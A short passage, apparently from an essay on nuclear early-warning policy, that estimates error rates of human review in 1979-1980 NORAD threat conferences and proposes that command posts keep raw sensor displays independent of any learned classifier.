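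The statistical evidence for human review is also limited. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America without mistakenly declaring an attack. The calculation used for test launches puts the 95 percent upper bound on their error rate at about 2 percent per conference. At roughly 100 such conferences a year, that rate would produce about two mistaken declarations annually. The true rate was surely much lower, since no missile attack conference had ever taken place. But most of the 147 cases were probably easy to judge, so they provide little evidence of how officers would handle a convincing false warning.

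Human review worked in 1979 and 1980 largely because officers could compare NORAD's warning with separate sensor data. A rule for learned classifiers could preserve this check by requiring every command post to have a display of sensor data that the classifier had not processed. Officers would need training and time to interpret the data, but no one would have to prove how often the classifier fails before the rule could be applied.
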